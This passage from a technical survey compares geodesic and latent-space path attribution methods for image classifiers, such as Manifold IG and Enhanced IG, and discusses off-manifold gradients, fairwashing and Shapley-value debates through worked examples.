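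Arvanitidis and colleagues discourage such shortcuts with the generator's own uncertainty. In their VAE, the generator produces a mean image μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for each output value, and an image is μ(z) + σ(z) · ε with ε random noise of mean 0 and variance 1. The Jacobian then has a fixed part and a random part. When they average JᵀJ over the noise, the cross terms vanish and two terms remain:

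Ḡ = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ

The second term makes a path longer wherever the uncertainty changes. If σ rises away from the data, paths into empty regions become long, so geodesics tend to follow the data.

This works only if σ rises there. An ordinary network trained to predict σ extrapolates poorly, so its estimates in empty regions may be high or low. Arvanitidis and colleagues instead model 1/σ² as a sum of bumps centred on clusters of training codes. The sum is close to zero far from every cluster, so σ is large there. They note that many public VAE implementations fix the variance at 1 everywhere. J_σ is then zero and no longer lengthens paths through empty regions. Zaher and colleagues' metric for Manifold IG uses only the Jacobian of the generated image, so it also lacks an uncertainty term.

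Even with a good σ, the term depends on changes in σ, not on its value. Suppose that σ for one output value rises from 0.1 to 1 as a path enters an empty region, stays at 1, and falls back to 0.1 at the far side. If the mean image doesn't change, this adds 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 to the length, however wide the region is. Arvanitidis and colleagues describe the effect as a "wall" around the data. The wall stops paths from wandering out, but once a path has crossed it, travelling further adds no length as long as σ and the mean image stay constant.

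Kim and Zhang penalise low probability directly. They minimise

Energy + w · ∫₀¹ −log p(g(z(t))) dt

where p is the generator's probability density on its surface. This cost accumulates for as long as the path stays in an unlikely region. On the digits, the new paths were longer but changed smoothly through realistic numerals. The weight w matters, though. On the ring, the two routes have energies of 2 and 4.93. If −log p averages 10 more through the hole than along the ring, the way round is better only when w exceeds 0.29. Kim and Zhang chose w by trial, with values between 0.003 and 0.1 for their data.

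### Separate pieces and tied routes

Data often fall into separate regions, such as images of cats and images of dogs with no animals in between. A continuous generator with a connected latent space can't reproduce this separation. Its surface must include invented images that join the regions, and every path on it from a cat to a dog passes through some of them. An uncertainty or probability term can steer the path through a shorter or likelier stretch of these images, but can't avoid them entirely. A black baseline is probably also separate from the rest of the data, in which case a path from it to an input has the same problem.

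There may also be several geodesics between the same two points. On the hill, the routes round the front and the back are equally short, and the starting push determines which one the algorithm finds. The line over the summit also satisfies the geodesic equation, because each short piece of it is the shortest path between its own ends, though the whole line is far from the shortest route. Moving one endpoint slightly along the rim makes one of the side routes shorter, and moving it the other way makes the other shorter. A tiny change in the input can therefore switch the shortest path from one side of the hill to the other, and any attribution computed along that path may jump too.

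### Metrics from diffusion and energy-based models

VAEs tend to produce blurry images, so more recent work takes the geometry from stronger generative models, such as diffusion models. By learning to remove noise added to training images, a diffusion model learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images, which points towards more probable images.

The pullback metric of a VAE has no useful counterpart in diffusion models. A standard diffusion model has as many latent dimensions as data dimensions, and *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that every pullback geodesic then decodes to a straight line in data space. This happens for the same reason as in the ring example, because if the generator covers the whole space, nothing prevents the shortest path from being straight.

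One response is to make distances depend on probability. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space*, use a length inversely proportional to density, so a path through probable images counts as shorter. Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Energy, Find the Path*, use an energy-based model, a network that assigns each input a number E(x) which is low where data are common. (This energy has nothing to do with the energy of a path.) They multiply ordinary squared distance by either

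αE(x) + β or 1/(α · exp(−E(x)) + β)

and choose α and β so that the factor is about 1 on the data and 1,000 far from them. A step in an empty region then counts as √1,000 ≈ 32 times as long as the same step among the data, so a long detour through the data can still be the shortest path.

Both metrics are designed to favour dense regions. To test their inverse-density metric, Bethune and colleagues computed paths between photographs of cats and dogs, using latent codes from a pretrained VAE. They scored the images along the paths by FID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Straight latent paths scored 42.5, and paths under the inverse-density metric scored 16.5. Two older metrics built directly from the training points scored 38.0 and 39.2, hardly better than the straight line. Bethune and colleagues note that FID evaluates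 the images one by one and can't show whether the whole path follows the manifold.

Saito and Matsubara object to favoring dense regions, because the most probable images under such models are often over-smoothed. Their metric is again JᵀJ, but J is the Jacobian of the score. Near the manifold, the score changes quickly when an image moves off it and slowly when the image moves along it. The metric therefore makes steps off the manifold longer than steps along it.

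A simple case shows how this differs from favouring density. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 10 in x₁ and 0.1 in x₂, which forms a long thin ridge. The score is (−x₁/100, −100x₂), and its Jacobian makes a unit step across the ridge 10,000 times as long as one along it. Suppose also that two distant points lie at x₂ = 0.2, where the density is 14% of that on the crest at the same x₁. The Jacobian is the same everywhere, so the geodesic of Saito and Matsubara between them is a straight line that stays at x₂ = 0.2. A density-based geodesic bends towards the crest and returns to x₂ = 0.2 at the end. For photographs, the equivalent path loses fine detail halfway and then regains it.

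On data arranged in a C shape, Saito and Matsubara measured how much the density varied along each path. The standard deviation was 0.070 with their metric, 0.107 with the density-based metric of Yu and colleagues, and 0.161 on the straight line. But their metric was designed to keep density constant, so this test favors it. Bethune and colleagues have the same problem on their synthetic data, because one of their scores is the total probability along the path, which rewards the preference for dense regions that they built in.

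Video offers a more independent check, because the true middle image exists. Saito and Matsubara took the first and third of three consecutive frames and predicted the second. The mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, were:

| Video clips | Straight line | Density-based geodesic | Score-Jacobian geodesic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes (21 clips) | 12.1 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| People moving (56) | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
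| Indoor and outdoor views (26) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

The straight line here runs through the model's noisy images rather than through pixel space. On natural scenes, the density-based path has a larger pixel error than this line but scores better on a measure of perceptual similarity. The results suggest that staying parallel to the manifold works better than heading for its densest part. They may not carry over to attribution, however, because consecutive frames are very similar, while an attribution path has to run from a blank image to a photograph.

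These geodesics are also computed among noisy images rather than clean ones. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same metric, reports poor results for geodesics computed without added noise, probably because the model has memorised individual training images and its score is very rugged on clean images. Saito and Matsubara therefore add noise to both end images, find the geodesic between the noisy versions and then remove the noise. This process slightly alters the end images.

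Finding the path took them 500 optimisation steps for each pair of photographs. Bethune and colleagues instead train one network φ to bend straight lines for any pair of ends:

x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ + 2t(1 − t) φ(x₀, x₁, t)

The last term vanishes at t = 0 and t = 1, so the endpoints stay fixed. *Walking the Score Manifold* (2026) combines a learned interpolator of this kind with Saito and Matsubara's metric, and uses the resulting paths to train a generative model. Such a network could produce an attribution path for each new photograph without optimising again, if its training included pairs with the chosen baseline at one end.

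## Integrating gradients along a learned manifold

Manifold IG, which Zaher and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes a path attribution along a geodesic on a VAE's surface. The VAE determines the path, and the classifier F only supplies the gradients. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a VAE, with encoder e and generator g, on a collection of images.
2. Pass every image through the VAE, and train the classifier on the reconstructions with their original labels.
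3. Encode the baseline and the input to get the codes z₀ and z_T.
4. Compute a geodesic between them, as a chain of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T.
5. Decode each code into an image.
6. At each image, multiply the derivative of F for each pixel by that pixel's change to the next image, and add up the products.

The attribution of pixel i is therefore

Aᵢ ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(g(zₖ)) · [gᵢ(zₖ₊₁) − gᵢ(zₖ)]

Along a curved path on the manifold, a pixel may brighten at one step and darken at another, which can't happen on IG's straight line, so the method has to multiply each change by the gradient at that step before summing.

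Zaher and colleagues tested the method on images of 37 cat and dog breeds from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset and 102 kinds of flower from Oxford 102 Flower. Each colour image is 192 by 192 pixels and has 110,592 values. The VAE compresses it into 64 numbers at each point of a 12 by 12 grid, or 9,216 in total. Published estimates of the dimension of image manifolds reach only a few hundred, so the VAE's surface probably extends in many directions in which real pet and flower images don't vary. Keeping a path on this surface is therefore a looser constraint than keeping it on the data manifold.

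VAEs tend to produce blurry images, so Zaher and colleagues added a perceptual loss, a training term that helps preserve structure and visible detail. They trained each VAE for 150 epochs, or passes through the data.

They computed the geodesic with the algorithm of Shao and colleagues, using the generator's exact derivatives instead of the encoder's because they found this crucial for accurate geodesics. The generator's Jacobian would have about a billion entries for each image on the path, but the algorithm never builds it. It needs only the product of a vector with this matrix, which one backward pass through the generator computes.

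The optimisation stops after 300 iterations, or earlier if the total squared gradient of the energy changes by no more than 0.1% between iterations. An early stop shows that progress has levelled off, which could happen before the path is a geodesic.

### The output along the two paths

Zaher and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph of a dog and a black baseline. Along the straight line, the classifier's output rises early and then stays flat for most of the path, while along the geodesic it rises gradually. The geodesic reveals the area around the nose first and then other parts, whereas the straight line brightens the whole dog at once. The researchers argue that the straight line introduces informative features too early, creating a plateau where noise would accumulate, and that the geodesic avoids this plateau.

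Both paths run through pixel space at constant speed, so the horizontal axis shows the fraction of the distance travelled along each. However, the geodesic is longer, because the straight line is the shortest path in pixel space. Suppose the output is flat for 70% of a line of length 100 and for 30% of a geodesic of length 250. The plateaus then have lengths of 70 and 75. The geodesic's plateau looks much shorter on the plot, but the pixels move slightly further along it, and speckle depends on that movement. A single photograph also can't show how often the output rises gradually.

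### Black and white images as endpoints

Zaher and colleagues wanted to compare Manifold IG with IG using the usual black and white baselines. A VAE trained on pets can't reproduce a plain black image properly, so they added black and white images to its training data.

This gives the generator a code for black but no examples of images between black and a pet. The classifier was not trained on such images either, because it learned from reconstructions of labelled photographs. Manifold IG's metric has no uncertainty term to lengthen paths through this empty region, so the path may stay on the generator's surface throughout but come close to real data only near its end.

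The images along the straight line don't lie on the generator's surface, but they are darker copies of a real photograph, which a classifier may handle better than an invented image. Adding black images to the training data lets the learned path start from black, but it doesn't show which of the two paths is more natural.

### Classifiers trained on reconstructions

Zaher and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1, on the VAE's reconstructions. They froze the main part of each network for the first 10 epochs, then trained the whole network for another 7.

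Training the classifiers on reconstructions matters for every result Zaher and colleagues report. The training images all lie exactly on the generator's surface, so the classifiers' gradients should be most reliable there, whereas the intermediate images on a straight path generally lie off it. Any advantage Manifold IG has on these classifiers may therefore shrink or disappear on a classifier trained on photographs. They write that their approach doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but they give no figures comparing these classifiers with ones trained on photographs.

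It also matters for completeness. The decoded path starts at x̂′ = g(e(x′)), the reconstruction of the baseline, and ends at x̂ = g(e(x)), the reconstruction of the input. By the chain rule, the attributions sum to

F(x̂) − F(x̂′)

Completeness for the original images would require F(x) − F(x′). The difference between the two totals is

[F(x) − F(x̂)] − [F(x′) − F(x̂′)]

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.95 and its reconstruction a score of 0.80. If reconstruction doesn't change the baseline's score, the attributions leave 0.15 of the photograph's score unexplained. If the baseline is a black image that scores 0.01 and its reconstruction scores 0.03, the gap grows to 0.17. The two errors can also cancel, so that the attributions add up to the correct total even though reconstruction changed both scores.

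The missing 0.15 isn't spread evenly over the explanation. Take a model with two features, broad shape s and fine texture r:

F = 0.8s + 0.15r

The baseline has s = r = 0 and the photograph has s = r = 1, so the photograph scores 0.95. If the generator reproduces shape but no texture, r is 0 in every decoded image and the reconstruction scores 0.80. Texture never changes along the path, so its attribution is zero. This would make it look as if the model ignores texture, although texture supplies 0.15 of the photograph's score. IG would attribute 0.80 to shape and 0.15 to texture, matching the terms of the model.

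### The other axioms

Zaher and colleagues state that Manifold IG, like any path method, satisfies completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. The sensitivity claim is too strong, because monotone paths guarantee sensitivity but a path on a curved surface can make a feature's value reverse direction.

One example is F = x₁x₂ with baseline (1, 0) and input (1, 1), where the data lie only on the three sides of the unit square other than the one joining these points. The path along the data lowers x₁ to 0, raises x₂ to 1, and then raises x₁ back to 1. The output stays at 0 until the last leg, where only x₁ changes. So x₁ gets an attribution of 1 and x₂ gets 0, even though only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input.

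The same freedom also affects ordinary cases, where two photographs always differ in more than one pixel. It lets black fur receive attribution even when the baseline is black, as black fur also can with Blur IG.

### Explaining a classifier already in use

Investigating a deployed classifier's mistake requires an explanation of that classifier, but retraining it on reconstructions, as Manifold IG prescribes, produces a different classifier. In the example with shape and texture, the new classifier would be trained without texture, so it would learn to rely on shape alone. An accurate explanation of the new classifier could therefore be wrong about the old one.

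One can instead leave the classifier unchanged and run it on decoded images. The attributions then describe the right network, but they omit the reconstruction gap, and the network processes images with the VAE's blur and artefacts. Measuring the gap takes only one extra prediction for the input and one for the baseline. A map whose attributions sum to 0.80 should at least be reported with the photograph's score of 0.95. If the classifier puts the reconstruction in a different category, the map has little to do with the original prediction.

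To close the gap, the path can run straight from x′ to x̂′, follow the surface to x̂, and then run straight to x. Completeness then holds for the original endpoints. In the example, r changes from 0 to 1 along the last segment, and texture receives its attribution of 0.15. The straight segments leave the generator's surface, and their gradients may be as erratic as any on IG's path, but the segments should be short if the VAE is good.

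Another option is to put the VAE permanently in front of the deployed classifier, so that the system classifies reconstructions. F(x̂) is then the system's real output, and there is no gap at the input. But this changes a working system for the sake of its explanations. If the VAE removes evidence, such as a small lesion in a retinal photograph, the system can no longer use it.

### Straight lines in latent space

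*Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) moved the path into latent space four years before Manifold IG. Its main application was RNA splicing, in which a cell removes some segments of an RNA molecule and joins the rest. The segments it can keep are called exons. The network it explains uses 1,357 features to predict how often cells in a given tissue keep a particular exon.

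Their Enhanced IG is a family of methods whose paths can be straight or run through neighbouring data points, in either the original feature space or an autoencoder's latent space. Later papers, including those by Zaher and colleagues, use the name only for the version with a straight path in latent space. This version needs no geodesic computation. It spaces codes evenly between z₀ and z_T, decodes them, and adds up gradients as Manifold IG does.

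For the latent paths, Jha and colleagues also build the predictor around the autoencoder. They train a network h on the latent codes and then join it to the encoder, so that

F(x) = h(e(x))

The network uses only the code, so texture that the encoder discards can't affect the prediction, and an explanation that omits it is correct for this model. Predictions for the original and its reconstruction can differ only if the two have different codes. However, the latent paths in this design explain a purpose-built model, whereas paths in the original space work for any network.

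Jha and colleagues also choose baselines differently. An exon of length 0 makes no biological sense, so they compare exons of interest with exons that cells always keep. The baseline can be that group's median, a random member, or the member closest to the input. For handwritten digits, they used the median of 300 images of a 3 as the baseline to explain why 300 images of a 5 are not 3s. The averaged map showed that ink has to be present at the top left and absent at the top right and bottom left. Such baselines lie in or near the data, so the autoencoder doesn't need artificial training images to reach them. However, they help explain why the network chose one class over another, and explaining why it detected a digit at all would require a different baseline.

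A straight latent path depends on how the autoencoder arranges its codes. If two generators produce the same surface but assign different codes to its points, the straight latent paths between two images may differ, but the geodesics are the same because length on the surface doesn't depend on the codes. This is the main theoretical advantage of Manifold IG over the straight latent path. Jha and colleagues checked how much the arrangement varies in practice by retraining their autoencoders with different architectures, data samples and starting values. They compared the neighbourhoods of data points and found rank correlations mostly between 0.70 and 0.95, which they considered stable. At the lower end of that range, the choice of autoencoder could still affect an individual attribution map.

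### Guided steps in latent space

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* that both latent methods choose their paths without using the classifier being explained, so the paths can run through regions where its gradients are noisy. Guided IG does use the classifier, but it changes pixels separately. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so changing some without the others soon produces an unnatural image.

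Their method, Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, applies the guided rule to latent coordinates. At each step it decodes the current code z, computes the classifier's gradient at that image, and converts it into latent coordinates:

∇_z F(g(z)) = Jᵀ ∇_x F(g(z))

where J is again the generator's Jacobian. It selects the 5% of coordinates with the smallest derivatives in absolute value and moves them towards their values in the input's code. A single latent coordinate affects many pixels at once, so each step changes the image in a coordinated way. The attributions are sums of gradient times pixel change over the decoded images, as in Manifold IG.

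If the generator's surface coincided with the data manifold and reconstruction were perfect, the path would stay on the manifold. Kim and colleagues prove results under that assumption and note that real VAEs don't meet it. Under the same assumption, any continuous latent path, including the straight one, would also stay on the manifold, so any advantage over Enhanced IG would have to come from the guidance.

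The method can explain existing classifiers. Kim and colleagues trained or fine-tuned theirs in the ordinary way and took the VAEs from published image generators, such as Stable Diffusion and MAR, which was trained on ImageNet. They close the reconstruction gap by replacing the two ends of the decoded path with the original baseline and photograph. The sum of the attributions then approximates F(x) − F(x′), with an error that depends on the number of steps and the quality of reconstruction. With 200 steps on ResNet-18, this error was 10% to 33% smaller than for Guided IG, depending on the dataset. They don't report the absolute error, so readers can't tell how much of the output the maps leave unexplained.

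Such an error could arise in the last step of the printed algorithm. The algorithm makes 199 guided steps and then sets all coordinates to their final values at once. Guided IG stops selecting a pixel once it reaches its final value, but this algorithm selects the coordinates with the smallest derivatives at each guided step, even if they are already at their final values. A coordinate whose derivative stays large may therefore not move until the last step, when it changes by the full amount. The method evaluates only one gradient for that step, just before the jump, and the step also has to cross the reconstruction gap.

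Measurements along the path fit this reading. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the classifier's confidence in the explained category averaged only 0.051 over the path, against 0.027 for Guided IG. If confidence rose evenly from 0 to 0.6, the average would be 0.3, so most of the rise must come very late. Kim and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the important gradients then come from images in which the object is complete. This late rise is very different from the gradual one that Zaher and colleagues showed for Manifold IG. The path still has a long plateau, at the beginning instead of the end, and the method relies on small latent derivatives to limit the noise from it.

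The choice of coordinates matters even more here than for a straight latent path. Rewriting the generator so that one latent coordinate is ten times as large for the same image reduces the derivative with respect to that coordinate to a tenth. The guided rule then tends to move that coordinate earlier, which changes the path and the attributions even though the surface and the classifier are unchanged.

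Kim and colleagues also examined whether the decoded images are realistic. They counted an image as supported by the data if its ResNet-18 features were close enough to those of real images. Only 57% of the images on their path met this test, compared with 40% on Guided IG's. The two paths hardly differed in their distance from a normal distribution fitted to real images (29.8 and 29.9). LPIPS, a perceptual distance, averaged 0.475 on their path and 0.665 on Guided IG's, but it was measured from the photograph being explained, so a realistic picture of another dog would have scored badly. Kim and colleagues treat LPIPS as a proxy for realism, and they admit that some images on their paths look like artefacts. One likely reason is that a code partway along the path combines some coordinates of a black image with others of a photograph, and the VAE never learned to decode such mixtures.

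A VAE with lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily produce a better attribution map. Of the four VAEs tested with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the one from the image generator Kandinsky had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest attribution score. A low reconstruction error means that the path's endpoints are accurate, but it is weak evidence about the images decoded from codes between them, which make up most of the path.

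### Paths from diffusion models

*Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024) addresses the same problem of intermediate images drifting away from the training data, but uses a diffusion model instead of a VAE. The path consists of straight segments. At each stage, the method draws images from a normal distribution centred around the target photograph, with progressively less noise until the photograph emerges. One can accumulate gradients along this path as IG does, and the paper reports that existing path methods can use it too.

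This construction doesn't compress the photograph into a short code. If the path ends at the photograph itself, there is no reconstruction gap at that end. The path comes from reversing the addition of noise and doesn't minimise any length, so it isn't a geodesic.

The intermediate images on the diffusion path are realistic in a narrower sense than decoded ones, because they resemble the noisy photographs that the diffusion model was trained on. A classifier trained on clean photographs may never have processed such images, and its gradients there could be just as erratic as on a faded copy. Because the method uses random draws, two runs on the same photograph can follow different paths and produce different maps unless one fixes the random numbers or averages over several runs. If the classifier being explained also steers the diffusion model towards its category, linearity is no longer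 guaranteed, as with Guided IG.

### Computing time

Zaher and colleagues name the training of the VAE and the computation of geodesics as the two added costs of Manifold IG, but give no timings. Kim and colleagues measured the time per image for ten pet photographs with ResNet-18, on a machine with four Nvidia B200 processors:

| Method | Path | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| IG | Straight in pixel space | 0.97 |
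| Guided IG | Pixels with small gradients first | 2.17 |
| Enhanced IG | Straight in latent space | 2.27 |
| Manifold-Aligned Guided IG | Latent coordinates with small gradients first | 5.10 |
| Manifold IG | Latent path after 2 geodesic iterations | 46.53 |

The times exclude training the VAE, which one does only once for a collection of images, or not at all with a published VAE.

The last row differs greatly from the original method, which allows up to 300 iterations. Manifold IG starts from the straight latent path, so most of the roughly 44 seconds it took beyond Enhanced IG went into two iterations. At 22 seconds each, 300 iterations would take about 1.8 hours per photograph. This estimate is rough because the VAE and the implementation differ from those of Zaher and colleagues, whose optimisation can also stop early.

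Kim and colleagues ran only two iterations with a small step size (5 × 10⁻⁵), which probably left the path close to its initial position. Their "Manifold IG" results therefore largely reflect a straight latent path and are weak evidence about attribution along a converged geodesic.

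## Whether a path on the manifold should be more faithful

A geodesic on a learned manifold can take over an hour to compute where IG takes a second, so it needs a good reason. The one that Zaher and colleagues give for Manifold IG rests on four premises:

1. Training constrains a network only on or near the data.
2. Elsewhere, the network's gradients are arbitrary.
3. An explanation should not depend on arbitrary gradients.
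4. A path on the data manifold avoids them.

If all four are true, Manifold IG should be more faithful than IG. But a path on the manifold still uses derivatives that the data don't determine, and some users need to know about those derivatives.

### What training leaves open

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that if the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold, then for any classifier there is another that gives the same output everywhere on the manifold but has almost any gradient one chooses there. The two have the same training and test error, and we could not distinguish them by collecting more data from the manifold. The data determine only the part of the gradient that points along the manifold, because that part describes how the output changes from one data point to the next.

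The theorem also limits how much the new gradient can differ from the chosen one. If no entry of either gradient exceeds 1/2, the mean squared difference is at most d/D, where d is the dimension of the manifold and D is the number of input values. For a 300-dimensional manifold and images of 150,528 values, this bound is about 0.002.

However, gradients that the data don't determine aren't necessarily erratic. Take a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose training inputs all have x₁ = x₂. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so both weights change by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. Weights that start at zero stay equal, while a random initial difference persists however long training lasts, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. The gradient off the data therefore depends on the starting weights and the training procedure.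 Real photographs also scatter around any smooth surface, so they constrain a network slightly off it.

Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, measured the gradients of one trained network on and off the data. It predicts Parkinson's disease from a brain scan and 1,654 genetic variants, each with the value 0, 1 or 2. The network turns these values into learned vectors, and the path has to run through the space of those vectors because the network doesn't accept a value such as 0.5. They compared the straight line with a path through the genotypes of real people in the training set:

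| Measurement | Straight line | Path through real genotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability accumulated along the path (negative log-likelihood) | 41.7 | 12.3 |
| Average length of the gradient | 2.81 | 1.12 |
| Variance of the gradient from step to step | 0.87 | 0.09 |

The gradients off the data are larger and much less steady, as the argument predicts, but a steep gradient may still describe the network correctly. Niwarthana and colleagues concede that every path in a high-dimensional space leaves the data and that attributions are often adequate anyway. Their own path crosses the gaps between neighbouring people in the data in straight lines. On average, a person differs from their nearest neighbour at 198 variants and from the baseline at 612.

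The two paths gave quite different explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.41 and 38% of the top 100 variants in common. This can happen only if the model combines features in a way that isn't a plain sum. In an additive model, F = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), the derivative for feature j depends on xⱼ alone, so every path gives

Aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ)

and the route makes no difference. Niwarthana and colleagues checked this condition by training a version of the network that treats the variants additively. It separated patients from healthy people less well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.681 against 0.732, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

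### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose that every X-ray of a diseased lung in a training set comes from a hospital that stamps a marker in the corner, and every X-ray of a healthy lung comes from a hospital that doesn't. Let m be 1 if the marker is present and 0 otherwise, and let l be 1 if there is a lesion and 0 otherwise. On the data, m always equals l, so a network that computes F = m gives the same outputs as one that computes F = l. They differ only off the data, where the first network would miss a lesion on an X-ray with no marker. An explanation that ignores how the networks behave off the data therefore can't show which one relies on the marker.

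Researchers have had the same dispute about Shapley values. Like Shapley–Shubik, these average over all orders of adding the features, but they fill in the missing features from the data. Interventional Shapley values draw the missing features independently of the ones present, so they evaluate the model on combinations that may never occur. Observational Shapley values draw them from cases that match the features present, which keeps the inputs realistic.

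For example, let F = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. At the input (1, 1), interventional values give 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while observational values give 0.6 and 0.4. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and x₂ comes first in half of the orders, so it receives 0.4 even though F does not depend on it.

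Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that observational and interventional values are each right for some purposes. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational values credited body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with features the model did use. They call observational values true to the data and interventional values true to the model. According to Chen and colleagues, Frye and colleagues, who estimate observational values with an autoencoder, object that interventional values rely on impossible data points.

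A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so Chen and colleagues tested how well each version helped applicants lower their predicted risk of default. They replaced as many as ten features with their averages, in order of attribution, and the interventional order lowered the risk much more than the other order did. This result was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear score with weights βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, a feature's interventional value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the amount the score falls when the feature is set to its average. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature and leave the others alone.

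In their other test, Chen and colleagues wanted to learn about biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so observational values recovered more of the 40. They note that training a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes has a similar effect. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore sometimes change the model instead of the explanation.

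They conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) replies that this preference is a value judgement, and that taking a model out of context makes its effect on real populations harder to assess. A credit model that never uses race can still treat racial groups differently through correlated features, and observational values can help reveal this.

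Path attribution on the manifold falls between these positions. It evaluates the network on realistic inputs, as observational values do, but it gives no attribution to a feature the network ignores, because that feature's derivative is zero everywhere. In the X-ray example, the data lie at the two ends of the line m = l, and a path along this line gives the marker the whole attribution for F = m and none for F = l, which exposes the faulty network. But the derivative with respect to m measures the effect of changing the marker while the lesion stays fixed, and the data contain no such case. The method succeeds here only because it uses gradients that the third premise rules out.

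### Derivatives that leave the manifold

The main objection to Manifold IG is that its path stays on the manifold but its partial derivatives do not. Take the product x₁x₂ again, and suppose that all data lie on the curve x₂ = x₁². Along this curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attributions are 1/3 and 2/3. Now consider another model,

G = x₁x₂ + λ(x₂ − x₁²)

The added term is zero everywhere on the curve, so the two models agree on all possible data, whatever the value of λ. But the term changes the derivatives by −2λx₁ and λ, and the attributions along the curve become

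A₁ = 1/3 − ∫₀¹ 2λx₁ dx₁ = 1/3 − λ

A₂ = 2/3 + ∫₀¹ λ dx₂ = 2/3 + λ

The attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 0 and 1 when λ = 1/3, and 4/3 and −1/3 when λ = −1. The data can't determine λ or, therefore, the attributions, even though the whole path lies on the manifold.

IG has the same problem to the same degree. Its attributions are 1/2 for each feature in the original model, and 1/2 − λ and 1/2 + λ in the new one. The new term is additive in the features, so it shifts each feature's attribution by the same amount whichever path is used.

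The general reason is that the gradient at a point on the manifold has a part along the manifold and a part N perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds ∫₀¹ Nᵢ γᵢ′(t) dt to the attribution of feature i. These contributions sum to zero across features because the path is always perpendicular to N. But individual contributions can be large, and the same cancellation produces speckle on a plateau of the straight-line path. An image manifold has far more directions perpendicular to it than along it, so N can produce a lot of speckle.

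Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank whose loan score is 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which is always 0.4 · income. It can then add 1,000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score without changing it for any real applicant. For a man whose income is 1, with a woman who has no income as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.8 to gender, 0.1 to income and 0 to taxes in the original model. In the altered model, gender still gets 1.8, but income gets 400.1 and taxes −400, so gender seems negligible. The equation for taxes defines a flat plane that already contains the straight line between the two applicants, so no choice of path on the plane could have prevented this change in the attributions.

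A path on the manifold does help when the model's unusual behaviour begins further from the data. If the added term is instead λ(x₂ − x₁²)², both the term and its first derivatives are zero on the curve, so the attributions along it stay at 1/3 and 2/3. The straight line leaves the curve, and IG's attributions shift to 1/2 − λ/3 and 1/2 + λ/3, which are −1/2 and 3/2 when λ = 3. The case for Manifold IG therefore needs a stronger premise than the original argument provides, namely that the network is well behaved in a small region around the manifold and erratic only beyond it.

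Ordinary image classifiers may not meet that condition, since adversarial changes like the one to the microscope picture require the output to be steep very close to the data. Training a classifier on a VAE's reconstructions, as Zaher and colleagues did, probably doesn't help, because those images don't directly constrain derivatives in directions that leave the generator's surface. The network's earlier training on photographs may still constrain them somewhat.

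One clear advantage of the manifold path is that the data constrain the model's output all along it. In the example with λ(x₂ − x₁²), the output along this path rises from 0 to 1 in the same way for every λ. On the straight line with λ = 10, it reaches 2.75 halfway and later falls to 1. A manifold path can therefore reliably show when the output changes, but dividing each change among the features still requires derivatives that the data don't determine.

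### Projecting the gradient onto the manifold

Anders and colleagues propose to keep only the part of an explanation that points along the manifold. Applied to a path attribution, this means projecting each gradient onto the tangent, the flat space that touches the manifold at the current point:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (P∇F)ᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt

where P is the projection. Completeness survives, because the discarded part of the gradient contributes nothing to the total.

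On the curve x₂ = x₁², the tangent at (s, s²) points in the direction (1, 2s). The gradient of x₁x₂ there is (s², s), and its projection is

P∇F = 3s²/(1 + 4s²) · (1, 2s)

The attributions are therefore

A₁ = ∫₀¹ 3s²/(1 + 4s²) ds ≈ 0.335

A₂ = ∫₀¹ 12s⁴/(1 + 4s²) ds ≈ 0.665

The gradient of λ(x₂ − x₁²) is perpendicular to the curve, so the projection removes it, and every λ gives the same result. For the bank, both models now give 1.8 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.014 for taxes, and the discrimination is visible again.

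However, the projection can credit features that the model ignores. Taxes received 0.014 even though the original model doesn't use them. For F = x₂ on the same curve, x₁ gets about 0.40. In the X-ray example, a path along the line m = l gives the marker and the lesion 1/2 each, whichever one the network uses. The projection makes the explanation independent of the network's behaviour off the data, so the faulty network and the sound one get the same explanation.

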